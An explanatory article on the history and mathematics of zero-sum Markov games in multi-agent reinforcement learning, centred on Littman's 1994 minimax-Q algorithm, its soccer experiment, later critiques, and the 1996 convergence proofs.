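# Zero-sum Markov games in early multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the critics of that starting point

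## Markov games and Q-learning before 1994

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, from the rewards and penalties that follow its actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers share one environment, and what each earns depends on what the others do. Michael Littman's 1994 paper, *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought a model from game theory into this field, along with a learning algorithm, minimax-Q, for two players with exactly opposed interests. Extending the method to players whose interests only partly conflict proved much harder, and by 2007 Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager were asking what multi-agent learning was trying to achieve.

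Littman combined two older theories, one from reinforcement learning about a single decision-maker acting over time and one from game theory about several decision-makers acting at once. The later dispute uses terms from both.

### One decision-maker: Markov decision processes and Q-learning

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a single decision-maker in a world where actions and chance together determine how one state leads to the next. It has states S, actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The mathematician Richard Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, had a factory machine in mind. The state records how many items the machine has produced since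 someone last examined each of its possible sources of trouble. The actions are to keep producing, to inspect, or to replace a part, and the aim is to keep the expected cost of production low.

Rewards arrive over many steps, and the decision-maker usually adds them up by discounting. A reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 in total rather than infinity. Littman points out that γ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move. The first theory of Markov games used a chance of stopping instead of a discount.

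A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted reward of taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-values and the values V(s) of the states satisfy two equations:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over next states s′

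V(s) = max Q(s, a), taken over actions a

If T and R are known, these equations can be solved by value iteration, which starts with a guess for V, computes the right-hand sides, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats until the values converge. Every MDP has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, so once the Q-values are known, choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state is enough.

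Christopher Watkins proposed Q-learning in 1989 for a learner who knows neither T nor R. The learner keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, b)), with the maximum over actions b

The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the entry rises from 2 to 2.35. The rule does not include the transition probabilities, which affect the entry through how often each next state occurs.

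Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that these estimates converge to the optimal Q-values with probability 1. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and a learner that tries every pair infinitely often. The learning rates for each pair must also have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The rates are then large enough in total to correct a bad initial estimate, and the later ones are small enough for random variation to average out.

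The theorem also requires a stationary environment, meaning that T and R don't change, and the proof makes it fairly clear why. Watkins and Dayan imagine each step of experience written on a card and the cards stacked in a deck. From the deck they construct an artificial decision process that replays recorded steps, choosing among them with coin flips weighted by the learning rates. The learner's estimates after n steps are exactly the optimal Q-values of this card game at level n. As the deck grows, the card game comes to match the real environment, because each card for a given state and action is a draw from the same distribution. If that distribution drifts, the old cards no longer describe the current environment and the argument no longer holds. Another learner in the environment causes such drift when it changes its behaviour.

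### Several decision-makers at once: matrix games

Game theory starts from the opposite simplification, with many players and no passage of time. In a matrix game, all players simultaneously choose an action from their own sets, and their combined choices determine each player's payoff. A player may choose a single action (a pure strategy) or randomise over several (a mixed strategy).

How well a strategy does in a matrix game depends on the other players, so "the best policy" doesn't have the plain meaning it has in an MDP. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) illustrates this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; player 1 wins a dollar from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. In the table, player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

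| Matching pennies (zero-sum) | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, player 1 should show heads if player 2 shows heads, and tails if player 2 shows tails. Game theorists therefore define a best response as a strategy that earns the most possible against given strategies of the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every matrix game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player shows heads with probability one half.

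Matching pennies is a zero-sum game: one player's gain is always the other's loss. At the other extreme stand common-payoff games, in which all players receive the same reward at every outcome. Take two friends who want to meet, either at a café or at a station, and who both prefer the café:

| Meeting (common-payoff) | Café | Station |
|---|---|---|
| **Café** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Station** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

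The friends' interests don't conflict, but they still have a problem coordinating. Both going to the café is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the station, because a friend who switches alone gets 0. Even if they know the whole table, neither can work out from it what the other will do.

Between the extremes lie the general-sum games, where interests partly agree and partly clash. (Strictly the term covers every game, and Bowling and Veloso count common-payoff games under it; the narrower use is handier here.) The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example:

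| Prisoner's dilemma (general-sum) | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is the best response to either action, so the only equilibrium is for both players to defect and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

### The minimax theorem, and rock-paper-scissors as a linear program

In zero-sum games, judging each strategy by its worst case removes the dependence on the opponent. A player's minimax value, or security level, is the most they can guarantee on average whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, a player can guarantee only −1 by sticking to one action but can guarantee an average of 0 by mixing the two evenly.

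John von Neumann proved in 1928, in a paper that *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* places at the foundation of two-person zero-sum theory, that this guarantee is as good as one could hope for. Write R(a, o) for player 1's payoff when player 1 takes action a and the opponent takes action o, and let π and σ be the mixed strategies of player 1 and of the opponent. The minimax theorem states that

max over π of min over o of Σ π(a) R(a, o) = min over σ of max over a of Σ σ(o) R(a, o)

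where the first sum runs over a and the second over o. On the left, player 1 commits to a mixture first and the opponent replies with whatever hurts most. On the right, the opponent commits first and player 1 replies. One would expect the second mover to have an advantage, and with pure strategies that is often so: in matching pennies the left side would be −1 and the right side +1. Once both may randomise, the gap closes, and the common number is the value of the game. A pair of strategies that attain it is a Nash equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso write that a zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium, which is slightly too strong (if every payoff is 0, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium). It is the value that is unique.

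The left-hand side is also easy to compute. Littman works through rock-paper-scissors, with these payoffs to the player who picks the row:

| | vs. rock | vs. paper | vs. scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and suppose that the player wants to be sure of at least V on average. Each opposing action then gives one constraint:

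- against rock, p − s ≥ V
- against paper, s − r ≥ V
- against scissors, r − p ≥ V

The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. The task is to maximize V subject to these conditions. Because the objective and conditions are all linear, this is a linear program, which general methods can solve efficiently. This one is simple enough to solve by hand. Adding the three inequalities cancels the left sides and leaves 0 ≥ 3V, so V can't exceed 0. Setting V = 0 gives p ≥ s, s ≥ r and r ≥ p, which can all hold only if the three probabilities are equal. The value is therefore 0, and each probability is 1/3.

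The weights are equal because the payoffs are symmetric across the three moves. If every win with rock counted double, the same steps would give rock 1/4, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4.

The even mixture is safe, but it does not exploit weak opponents. Against one who always plays rock, it still averages 0, while paper, the best response, scores 1 every time. Littman describes the criterion as preferring conservative strategies, which can hold any opponent to a draw, over daring ones that win a lot against some opponents and lose a lot to others. Critics later questioned whether a learner should follow this criterion.

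Players don't need to randomize their moves in alternating games such as backgammon and tic-tac-toe. The player whose turn it is can see the position, and each available action has a definite value, so no random mixture of actions can do better than the best one. Randomizing also hides nothing, because the opponent sees the move before replying. If a player had to show their hand first in rock-paper-scissors, a competent opponent would win every time, even if the hand were chosen at random. When moves are simultaneous, the opponent must act before seeing the choice, so unpredictability has value. In alternating games, one can therefore replace the linear program with a maximum over one's own actions of the minimum over the opponent's replies.

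### Markov games

A Markov game, which game theorists more often call a stochastic game, puts the two models together. It consists of

- a number of players n
- a set of states S
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each player i
- a reward function Rᵢ for each player, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and everybody's actions

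In each state of a Markov game, the players face a matrix game called the stage game. They choose actions simultaneously, collect their rewards, and move to another state. Each player tries to maximise their own expected discounted reward. Best response and Nash equilibrium are defined as in matrix games, with policies in place of one-shot strategies.

The two older models, MDPs and matrix games, are special cases of Markov games. A Markov game is an MDP if it has one player, or if every player but one has only a single available action. A Markov game with a single state is a matrix game, or a repeated game if the players play it repeatedly.

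The definition also shows what happens to a Q-learner that ignores the other players. If the others all keep to fixed stationary policies, the remaining player's problem is equivalent to an MDP, as Neyman observes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. The transition probabilities and rewards in this MDP are averages over the other players' random actions, and Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies. But if the others are learning too, these averages shift whenever those players change their policies, and the theorem no longer applies.

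### Shapley's result of 1953

The basic theory of the zero-sum case dates from Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), in which two players move among finitely many positions. At each position both choose an action, one pays the other an amount that depends on the two choices, and the game then either stops or passes to another position. Every pair of choices has a positive probability of stopping the game. If s is the smallest of these probabilities and M the largest possible payment, the expected total that changes hands is at most M/s, as Kalogiannis (2021) shows in the lecture notes *Shapley's Stochastic Games*. Setting all the stopping probabilities equal to s is mathematically equivalent to discounting with γ = 1 − s.

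Von Neumann's theorem does not directly cover such a game, a German-language review of *Stochastic Games* notes, because play has no upper limit on its length. Shapley nevertheless showed that the game has a value from every starting position, and that the values are the only solution of a set of equations, one per position:

V(k) = val (payment + Σ p(l) V(l)), summed over positions l

Here val is the minimax value of a matrix game. Each cell of the matrix for position k holds the immediate payment for that pair of choices plus the values of the possible next positions, weighted by their probabilities p(l). A game of unlimited length thus reduces to a finite list of matrix games. Both players also have optimal strategies that are stationary, so they can ignore the history of play.

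A small game illustrates the equation. Two players show coins, and player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if they match and nothing if they differ. After two heads, a fair coin decides whether they play again; every other outcome ends the game. If V is the value of the game, two heads are worth 1 + V/2 to player 1, two tails are worth 1, and a mismatch is worth 0. Solving the matrix game with an initial guess of V = 0 gives 0.5. Putting 0.5 back into the matrix and solving again gives 0.556. The next rounds give 0.561 and 0.5615, and the limit is about 0.5616. At the limit, each player shows heads about 44 per cent of the time, because player 2 has more to lose from a match on heads and player 1 must allow for that.

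The same loop works for any game of Shapley's type, from any starting guess, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − s. Bowling and Veloso describe it as nearly identical to value iteration for MDPs, with val in place of max. The chance of stopping, or a discount, matters here. Littman notes that without discounting, some Markov games have no optimal strategy, because a player can do better by putting off a risky action forever.

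Shapley's paper on stochastic games appeared in October 1953, before Bellman's on the Markovian decision process, which is dated April 1957. Littman's 1994 paper mentions the name "stochastic game" and cites a game theory textbook for the convergence of value iteration. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman wrote that he had only later found out that some of the convergence results were older than MDPs. He had thought of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs, and concluded that MDPs are a restriction of Markov games. A tribute from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, *Lloyd Shapley a founding giant of game theory*, credits Shapley's paper with starting the study of MDPs. That is generous, since Bellman was developing dynamic programming, a general theory of multi-stage decisions, at about the same time and had published a survey, *The Theory of Dynamic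 Programming*, by 1954. But a single decision-maker with a chance of stopping is certainly a special case of Shapley's model.

Shapley's procedure computes a solution to a game when every payment and transition probability is known in advance. Q-learning doesn't need this information, but it allows for only one decision-maker. Littman's minimax-Q kept Q-learning's learning rule but replaced max with val, the minimax value of a matrix game.

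## Littman's 1994 paper and the minimax-Q algorithm

Littman came to game theory through a video game called "sumo", designed by his mentor David Ackley. He wanted to train a player for it with reinforcement learning but, as he recalled in the 2019 retrospective, realised that Q-learning could not produce a good one. A sumo player has to behave somewhat randomly to fool the opponent. Q-learning settles on a single best action in each state, and an opponent who knows that action can prepare for it.

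Littman's broader complaint in the 1994 paper is that an MDP allows only one agent to adapt. The MDP must represent all other agents through its transition function T, which is fixed. Littman called this view "solipsistic" because it treats other agents as part of the environment.

Littman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making* (1996), mentions the penalty shot in hockey, where the shooter aims high or low while the goalie commits to blocking one or the other. If the goalie usually blocks low, a Q-learner that treats the goalie as part of the environment will learn to shoot high, and will do badly once the goalie changes habits. Littman notes, for games with alternating moves, that even against a fixed opponent the single-agent Q-learning rule converges to the best counter-policy, which may not be the minimax policy.

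Littman instead made the opponent's action a separate part of the model, but only for two players with exactly opposed interests. One reward function is then enough for both, because the agent tries to maximize it and the opponent tries to minimize it. In a zero-sum game, an opponent who pursues its own interest does the agent as much harm as it can, so planning for a sensible opponent is the same as planning for the worst case. This is no longer true when the players' interests are partly shared, and the agent then needs some other theory of what the opponent will do.

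Littman acknowledged in the 1994 paper that the restriction to two-player zero-sum games "makes it impossible to consider important phenomena such as cooperation". He defended it as a first step that already covered both MDPs and two-player zero-sum matrix games, and in his closing discussion he mentioned cooperative and multi-player theory as a possible source of further ideas.

Littman had wanted to do more than his 1994 paper suggested. In the retrospective, he says that the general-sum case really interested him, but that he had nothing concrete by the deadline. He "kind of brushed it off", expecting to have something to say by the next deadline. Several papers later, he doubted whether anyone could meaningfully solve the general-sum case. He also wished that he had set out in 1994 what was known about it, which might have saved other people a lot of trouble. He was thinking of a follow-up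 paper whose treatment of general-sum games he found unsatisfactory. He doesn't name it, but the description fits the paper that introduced Nash-Q, an extension of Q-learning to such games. The starting point that critics later attacked resulted partly from a conference deadline. Littman had noted in the thesis that game theorists regard two-player zero-sum games as the simplest type and in many ways the least interesting.

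### The algorithm, line by line

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state and action, while minimax-Q stores one for each combination of a state s, an action a of the agent and an action o of the opponent. This number, Q(s, a, o), estimates the discounted reward the agent can expect if the players choose a and o now and both play optimally afterwards. The algorithm treats the numbers for each state as the payoff matrix of a matrix game, with the agent's actions as rows and the opponent's as columns. The agent also stores a value V(s) for each state and a policy π(s, a), the probability of choosing a in s.

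At the start, every Q(s, a, o) and every V(s) equals 1, the policy gives all actions equal probability, and the learning rate α is 1. Each step of play then goes as follows.

1. With a small probability, which Littman calls explor, the agent picks an action uniformly at random. Otherwise it draws one from its current policy for state s.
2. Both players move. The agent observes its reward r, the next state s′ and the opponent's action o.
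3. The agent changes one entry of its table: Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α (r + γ V(s′)).
4. It solves a linear program for the state it has just left, to find the policy π(s, ·) that maximises the minimum over o of Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a, o), summed over a.
5. It sets V(s) to the minimum that this policy attains.
6. It multiplies α by a constant, decay, slightly smaller than 1.

The third line is Watkins's rule with V(s′) in place of the maximum over the next state's actions. The program in the fourth line has the same form as the one for rock-paper-scissors, with Q-values as payoffs and one constraint for each action of the opponent. When the agent arrives in s′, it looks up the V(s′) it stored the last time it left that state, or the initial 1 if it has never been there before, rather than computing the value afresh. It solves the linear program for s, because the table for s has just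 changed.

The agent needs the random moves in the first line even though its policy is itself random. The policy mixes actions to be unpredictable, and it can give zero probability to an action that looks bad only because of a few unlucky early results. The random moves let the agent try such an action again.

In the experiments, Littman set explor to 0.2 and decay to about 0.9999954. This decay was a practical choice for a run of known length, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 after half a million steps and to 0.01 after a million. The rate falls at every step, whichever entry the agent updates, so an entry first reached late in training has little chance to move far from its starting value. Learning rates that shrink by a constant factor also have a finite sum. Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires an infinite one, so this schedule would lack the theorem's guarantee even for a single learner in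 a fixed environment.

The fourth line makes the algorithm computationally demanding, because a million steps of play require solving a million linear programs. Littman acknowledged that this was "somewhat problematic". He suggested that approximate solutions might be enough, or that iterative methods could start from the previous answer, since the table for a state changes by only one entry at a time. Games with alternating moves, such as checkers or backgammon, need no linear program.

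Minimax-Q also needs more information than Q-learning does. As Littman explains in his thesis, an agent must see its opponent's action to know which Q-table entry to update. It doesn't need to see the opponent's reward, which in a zero-sum game is the negative of its own. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a 2021 blog post, criticizes researchers for sometimes citing the 1994 paper for games in which players see only part of the state, because Littman assumed that both states and actions are fully visible.

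### One update by hand

Suppose that the agent has just moved from s to s′, and that its stored table for s′ looks like this:

| Q-values in s′ | Opponent's action 1 | Opponent's action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Own action 1** | 2 | 0 |
| **Own action 2** | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability of the agent's first action. The agent expects 2p if the opponent plays its first action and 1 − p if it plays its second. Raising p increases the first value and decreases the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Setting 2p = 1 − p gives p = 1/3. The policy for s′ is therefore (1/3, 2/3), and its value is 2/3.

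The agent is less likely to choose the action that could earn 2, because if it chose that action more often, the opponent would switch to the second column, where that action earns 0. Playing any single action every time guarantees only 0.

Now take an old entry Q(s, a, o) of 1, a reward of 0, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. The new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The new entry is halfway between 1 and 0.6:

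Q(s, a, o) ← 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

If the agent had used the largest entry for s′ instead of the minimax value, the evidence would have been 1.8 and the new entry 1.4. The agent could collect that much only if the opponent chose the action that goes with that largest entry.

The agent must still recompute its policy for s. Suppose that s also has two actions on each side and that the other three entries still have their starting value of 1. If the entry that fell to 0.8 belongs to the agent's first action, the linear program now puts all the weight on the second, which still seems to guarantee 1. V(s) stays at 1 until an entry for the second action falls too. In Littman's test game, soccer, an immediate goal is worth 1, so an untried entry has the same value as scoring.

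### The soccer experiment

Two players, A and B, occupy different squares of a 4-by-5 grid, and one of them has the ball. On each turn, both choose among five actions: north, south, east, west and stand. The program then carries out the two moves in random order. If a player tries to enter the other's square, the move fails and the player already there gets or keeps the ball. Standing where the attacker wants to go is therefore a good defense. A player who carries the ball into the correct goal scores one point, after which both return to their starting squares and the ball goes to one of them at random. The discount factor is 0.9.

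Littman shows a position in which the attacker, A, needs a random policy. A clever defender can block any fixed choice forever, so A can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving south.

The game has only 760 states, because one player can occupy any of 20 squares, the other can occupy any of the remaining 19, and either can have the ball. Minimax-Q's table has 25 entries for each state, or 19,000 in all. Q-learning ignores the opponent's action, so its table has 3,800 entries.

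Littman trained four policies for a million steps each:

- MR, by minimax-Q against an opponent who moved at random
- MM, by minimax-Q against another minimax-Q learner
- QR, by Q-learning against the random opponent
- QQ, by Q-learning against another Q-learner

In the two cases of self-play, each learner had its own tables. All four used the same settings for exploration and learning rate.

After training, he froze the policies and tested them in three ways. The first was a match of 100,000 steps against the random player. Each step had a 0.1 probability of ending the game in a draw, to imitate the discount factor. The second test was against a player he had written by hand, with simple fixed rules for scoring and blocking, which won 99.5 per cent of its games against the random player. For the third, he trained a new Q-learner, the challenger, to beat each frozen policy. This was an attempt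 to measure each policy's worst case, since playing against a frozen policy is an ordinary MDP, for which Q-learning is a suitable method.

The table gives the percentage of games won and, in brackets, the number of games that ended in a goal.

| Opponent | MR | MM | QR | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3% (6,500) | 99.3% (7,200) | 99.4% (11,300) | 99.5% (8,600) |
| Hand-built player | 48.1% (4,300) | 53.7% (5,300) | 26.1% (14,300) | 76.3% (3,300) |
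| Own trained challenger | 35.0% (4,300) | 37.5% (4,400) | 0.0% (5,500) | 0.0% (1,200) |

All four policies beat the random player almost every time, so winning against it was not a test of quality. The number of games each policy finished is more informative. QR, which was trained to beat exactly this opponent, finished far more games than the rest. MR was also trained against the random player, but to play as though it faced an ideal opponent, and it was slower to score.

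The third test was the one minimax-Q was designed for. The game is fair, so its value is 0, and an optimal policy averages at least 0 against any opponent. Each goal counts +1 or −1, so an optimal policy must win at least half of the games that end in a goal. A converged minimax-Q policy should therefore have won about 50 per cent of those games against the strongest possible challenger.

Neither MR nor MM won half its games against its challenger. MM won only 37.5 per cent, so Littman's comment that it was beatable "but only barely so" is generous. He attributed the shortfall to too little training. A million steps spread over 19,000 entries come to about 53 updates each on average, and far fewer in positions that seldom arose. The gap between MR and MM also suggests too little training, because the choice of training opponent should make no difference after convergence. Before convergence,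 a strong opponent helps by leading the game into the positions that matter. MM might have done even worse against a better challenger, since each challenger was itself only a Q-learner with limited training.

QR and QQ never scored against their challengers. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence.

The percentages slightly overstate minimax-Q's advantage. Every game in the table ended with one goal, so one can also work out goal differences. Over 100,000 steps, MM finished about 1,100 goals behind its challenger, MR about 1,300 and QR 5,500. QQ never scored, but conceded only 1,200. Goal difference is closer than the share of games won to the reward that the players were trying to maximise, and on that measure QQ's defence almost made up for its failure to score. The third test clearly shows that QR was easy to exploit,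 but it shows a much smaller gap between QQ and the two minimax policies than the winning percentages, 0 against 37.5, suggest.

QQ won 76.3 per cent of its games against the hand-built player, which surprised Littman. Training two Q-learners against each other had no mathematical justification, and in practice both tended to stop learning too early, though some researchers had reported great success with the approach, including Gerald Tesauro with his backgammon program TD-Gammon. When Littman examined the policies, he found that QQ had by luck arrived at a defence that suited this opponent very well, though the hand-built player still won nearly a quarter of the games. QR had happened on a strategy that didn't suit this opponent at all, and he thought that a slightly different opponent would have reversed the two results.

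That explanation fits the theory. The minimax criterion guarantees only a win rate of at least about 50 per cent against the hand-built player. The hand-built player followed fixed rules, so it had weaknesses, and a policy that happened to exploit them could win far more than half its games. MR and MM came out near 50 per cent, as the theory suggests. But Littman trained only one policy of each kind, so we can't tell from the scores how much of QQ's and QR's results was luck. Rerunning the original program is probably impossible. When Junaso (2009), in *Littman's minimax-q learning*, asked a mailing list for code, Littman replied that his own was "too many moves ago and unlikely to be found".

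### Should the policies have gone on learning?

The most important objection is that Littman froze the policies during testing. Uther and Veloso (2003), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, written in 1997 and first put on the web, let both players learn throughout the test. They used a larger soccer game on a hexagonal grid, played 100,000 games for each pair of algorithms and repeated each match 20 times. Q-learning learned much faster than minimax-Q. The gap was small in the second half of the match, but minimax-Q never quite caught up.

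Uther and Veloso explained the result by arguing that a learner that keeps adapting doesn't need to randomise on purpose. Suppose a Q-learner always attacks on the left. Once the opponent learns to block the left, the learner's Q-value for that move falls and it switches to the right, until the opponent blocks that too. Over many games, these switches produce a mixture of moves close to the optimal one. Uther and Veloso agreed that a learner that stops adapting needs an explicit mixture if the opponent keeps learning.

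They also tried a learner that counts how often the opponent has made each move in a state and plays the best response to those frequencies. It beat minimax-Q both early and late in the match. Their worked example shows what such a learner gains and risks. The agent has two moves and the opponent three, with these expected rewards:

| | Opponent's move 1 | Opponent's move 2 | Opponent's move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
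| **Own move 1** | 500 | 150 | 375 |
| **Own move 2** | 175 | 450 | 200 |

The minimax policy plays the first move 53 per cent of the time and guarantees an average of 292. Suppose the opponent has used its three moves 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the time. The counting learner then always plays its first move, for an expected payoff of 332.5, while the minimax policy would average about 303 against the same opponent. If the opponent now switches to its second move, the counting learner gets 150 each time until its counts shift enough to change its choice, but the minimax policy still averages 292.

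Littman had anticipated the argument in 1994. He conceded that an agent that adapts continually can do without a safe fixed policy "to some extent", but warned that an opponent could in principle trick such an agent into learning a poor policy and then exploit that policy. He left building an opponent that could do this to an ordinary Q-learner for future work, and listed it again among the open problems in his thesis.

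Rock-paper-scissors, a game with one state, is a simple example of the trick. A Q-learner chooses the move with the highest entry in its table, apart from occasional exploration. An opponent who sees every move and reward, and knows the learning rule, can keep a copy of the table, predict the learner's choice and beat it. The learner adapts after each loss, but the copy changes in the same way. The learners in the hexagonal game played against other learning programs, which adapted to them but were not designed to mislead them. Those results show that continual learning can be enough against such programs, but they don't refute Littman's warning.

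By 2019, Littman acknowledged that the separation of training from testing was "awkward". He still thought it reasonable to want a finished policy that plays well without further learning, since researchers ask for this in supervised learning and single-agent reinforcement learning, and he saw no obvious reason to treat several agents differently. He saw a place both for testing frozen policies and for matches between learners. A frozen policy that will face opponents who study it needs protection against the worst case, and the third soccer test measured that protection. A match between two learners measures how quickly each adjusts to the other, so a slow learner can lose even if it would eventually have reached an optimal policy.

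### The opponent's part in exploration

An ordinary Q-learner can make sure it tries every action because it chooses its own moves. Minimax-Q needs experience of every combination of its own action and the opponent's, but it chooses only its own action. Uther and Veloso concluded that the algorithm "requires your opponent's help to explore the space". By their reasoning, it should learn better from a random opponent, who tries every move, than from an excellent one who never makes certain moves.

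Littman's own results point slightly the other way, since MM did better than MR against both the hand-built player and the challengers. But both learners in MM's training moved at random a fifth of the time, so each of the opponent's five actions had a probability of at least 4 per cent on every turn. MM's training opponent was fairly strong and also explored, which a real adversary has no reason to do.

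Uther and Veloso ran into a further problem early in learning because their tables began at 0. After the agent had scored its first goal, the minimax value of the position before the goal remained 0, because the agent had seen only one of the opponent's possible replies. The value would rise only after the agent had seen the opponent fail with every reply. They got around this by treating an untried entry as equal to the lowest value already tried for the same action of the agent, and they considered the algorithm "almost useless" without some such repair. Littman's tables began at 1, so untried replies didn't keep a position's value at 0. Uther and Veloso's criticism therefore applies to minimax-Q with tables that start at 0, though the algorithm needs a cooperative opponent whatever the starting values are.

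Littman accepted the exploration objection in 2019. He wrote that an uncooperative opponent may expose minimax-Q to only a fraction of the states during training, and that the resulting policy may then play extremely poorly in the test. He preferred the approach of R-max, a later algorithm with a bound on the number of mistakes a learner makes over its lifetime.

Other complaints were about the playing field. As Littman remembers it, William Uther favoured hexagons because play on the rectangular grid stays in the middle and leaves much of the field unused. *Learning Team Strategies* (1998), a study of simulated soccer with continuous movement, ball bounces and friction, called the 1994 game a "tiny" grid world with two single opponents. Littman later agreed that the experiments were small and that one could call the paper "somewhat naive". The paper also offered no proof that minimax-Q converges.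 Littman believed that it did but couldn't prove it at the time, and the proof came after he began working with Csaba Szepesvári.

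## Why the zero-sum case could be solved, 1996 to 2008

Proving that minimax-Q converges was difficult because the agent learns from random samples and updates each entry in its table using other entries that are still wrong. Littman and Szepesvári proved it in 1996 with an argument that relies on special properties of zero-sum games.

### One value for each state

All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games* (Bab and Brafman, 2008) shows this by comparing two equilibria, (π, σ) and (π′, σ′), where the first player tries to raise the expected payoff V and the second tries to lower it. Since σ is a best response to π, switching to σ′ can't lower the payoff, so V(π, σ′) ≥ V(π, σ). Since π′ is a best response to σ′, V(π′, σ′) ≥ V(π, σ′). The second equilibrium is therefore worth at least as much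 as the first. Swapping the two equilibria in the argument gives the opposite inequality, so their values are equal.

Suppose (π, σ) and (π′, σ′) are both equilibria of a zero-sum game. Their payoffs V(π, σ) and V(π′, σ′) are equal, and V(π, σ′) lies between them, so it equals both. Each player can therefore take a strategy from a different equilibrium, and the two strategies still form an equilibrium. Each strategy also guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent, because the opponent cannot lower that payoff by deviating.

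None of this holds in the meeting game with the café and the station. One pure equilibrium is better than the other, and if the friends follow different ones, they miss each other. Each friend alone can guarantee an expected payoff of at most 2/3, by going to the café a third of the time, which is less than each would get if they met at either place.

A minimax-Q learner needs a single number for the value of the next state. In a zero-sum game, it can compute this number from its own Q-table, whichever equilibrium the opponent plays.

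### Why the errors shrink

The minimax value also changes little when the payoffs change little. Take two payoff matrices, R and R′, whose corresponding entries differ by at most e, and let their values be v and v′. Let π be a strategy that guarantees v under R. Against any action of the opponent, π earns at most e less under R′ than under R, so it guarantees at least v − e under R′. Hence v′ ≥ v − e. The same reasoning with the matrices exchanged gives v ≥ v′ − e, and so

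|v − v′| ≤ e

Mathematicians call an operation with this property a non-expansion. Now consider the exact form of the minimax-Q update, which uses the true rewards and transition probabilities:

new Q(s, a, o) = R(s, a, o) + γ Σ T(s, a, o, s′) val Q(s′), summed over next states s′

Suppose two tables differ by at most e in every entry. Their minimax values then differ by at most e in every state, and so do the weighted averages of those values. The update multiplies these averages by γ and adds the same rewards to both, so the new tables differ by at most γe.

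An update that shrinks all differences between tables by a fixed factor γ below 1 is a contraction. It has only one solution, because the update leaves a solution unchanged and so could not bring two of them closer together. If a table differs from that solution by at most e, then after n rounds it differs by at most γⁿe. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 falls below 0.01 after 44 rounds.

The optimal policy is less stable than the value. If one action always yields 0 and another always yields 0.01, the optimal policy is to play the second every time, but lowering the second action's payoff to −0.01 makes the first optimal. Using the wrong policy loses little, though, because a policy that is optimal for R′ guarantees at least v′ − e under R, and therefore at least v − 2e. Nash equilibrium payoffs in general-sum games don't have this stability, which caused problems when researchers tried to extend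 the method.

### The convergence theorem of 1996

The contraction argument applies to a player who knows the game and updates the whole table at once, but a learner updates one entry at a time, using whichever next state occurs. Littman and Szepesvári (1996) proved a theorem that connects the two cases in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*.

Suppose first that the learner knew the true value of every next state. The evidence for an entry would then be a series of random draws with the correct average, and a theorem that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951 shows that the entry converges to that average if the learning rates are suitable. In reality the learner has only its own estimates, but if these are wrong by at most E, the evidence is wrong by at most γE on average. The influence of the old entries fades, so all errors eventually fall to about γE, then to about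 γ²E, and so on. Littman and Szepesvári's theorem makes this reasoning precise for a large family of learning rules.

The family includes any rule that summarises the available actions with a non-expansion. The maximum, which gives ordinary Q-learning, and the minimax value, which gives minimax-Q, both qualify, as do the minimum, the mean and the median. A Boltzmann-weighted average, which gives exponentially more weight to higher values, does not. Szepesvári and Littman published an extended treatment, *Generalized Markov Decision Processes*, later in 1996.

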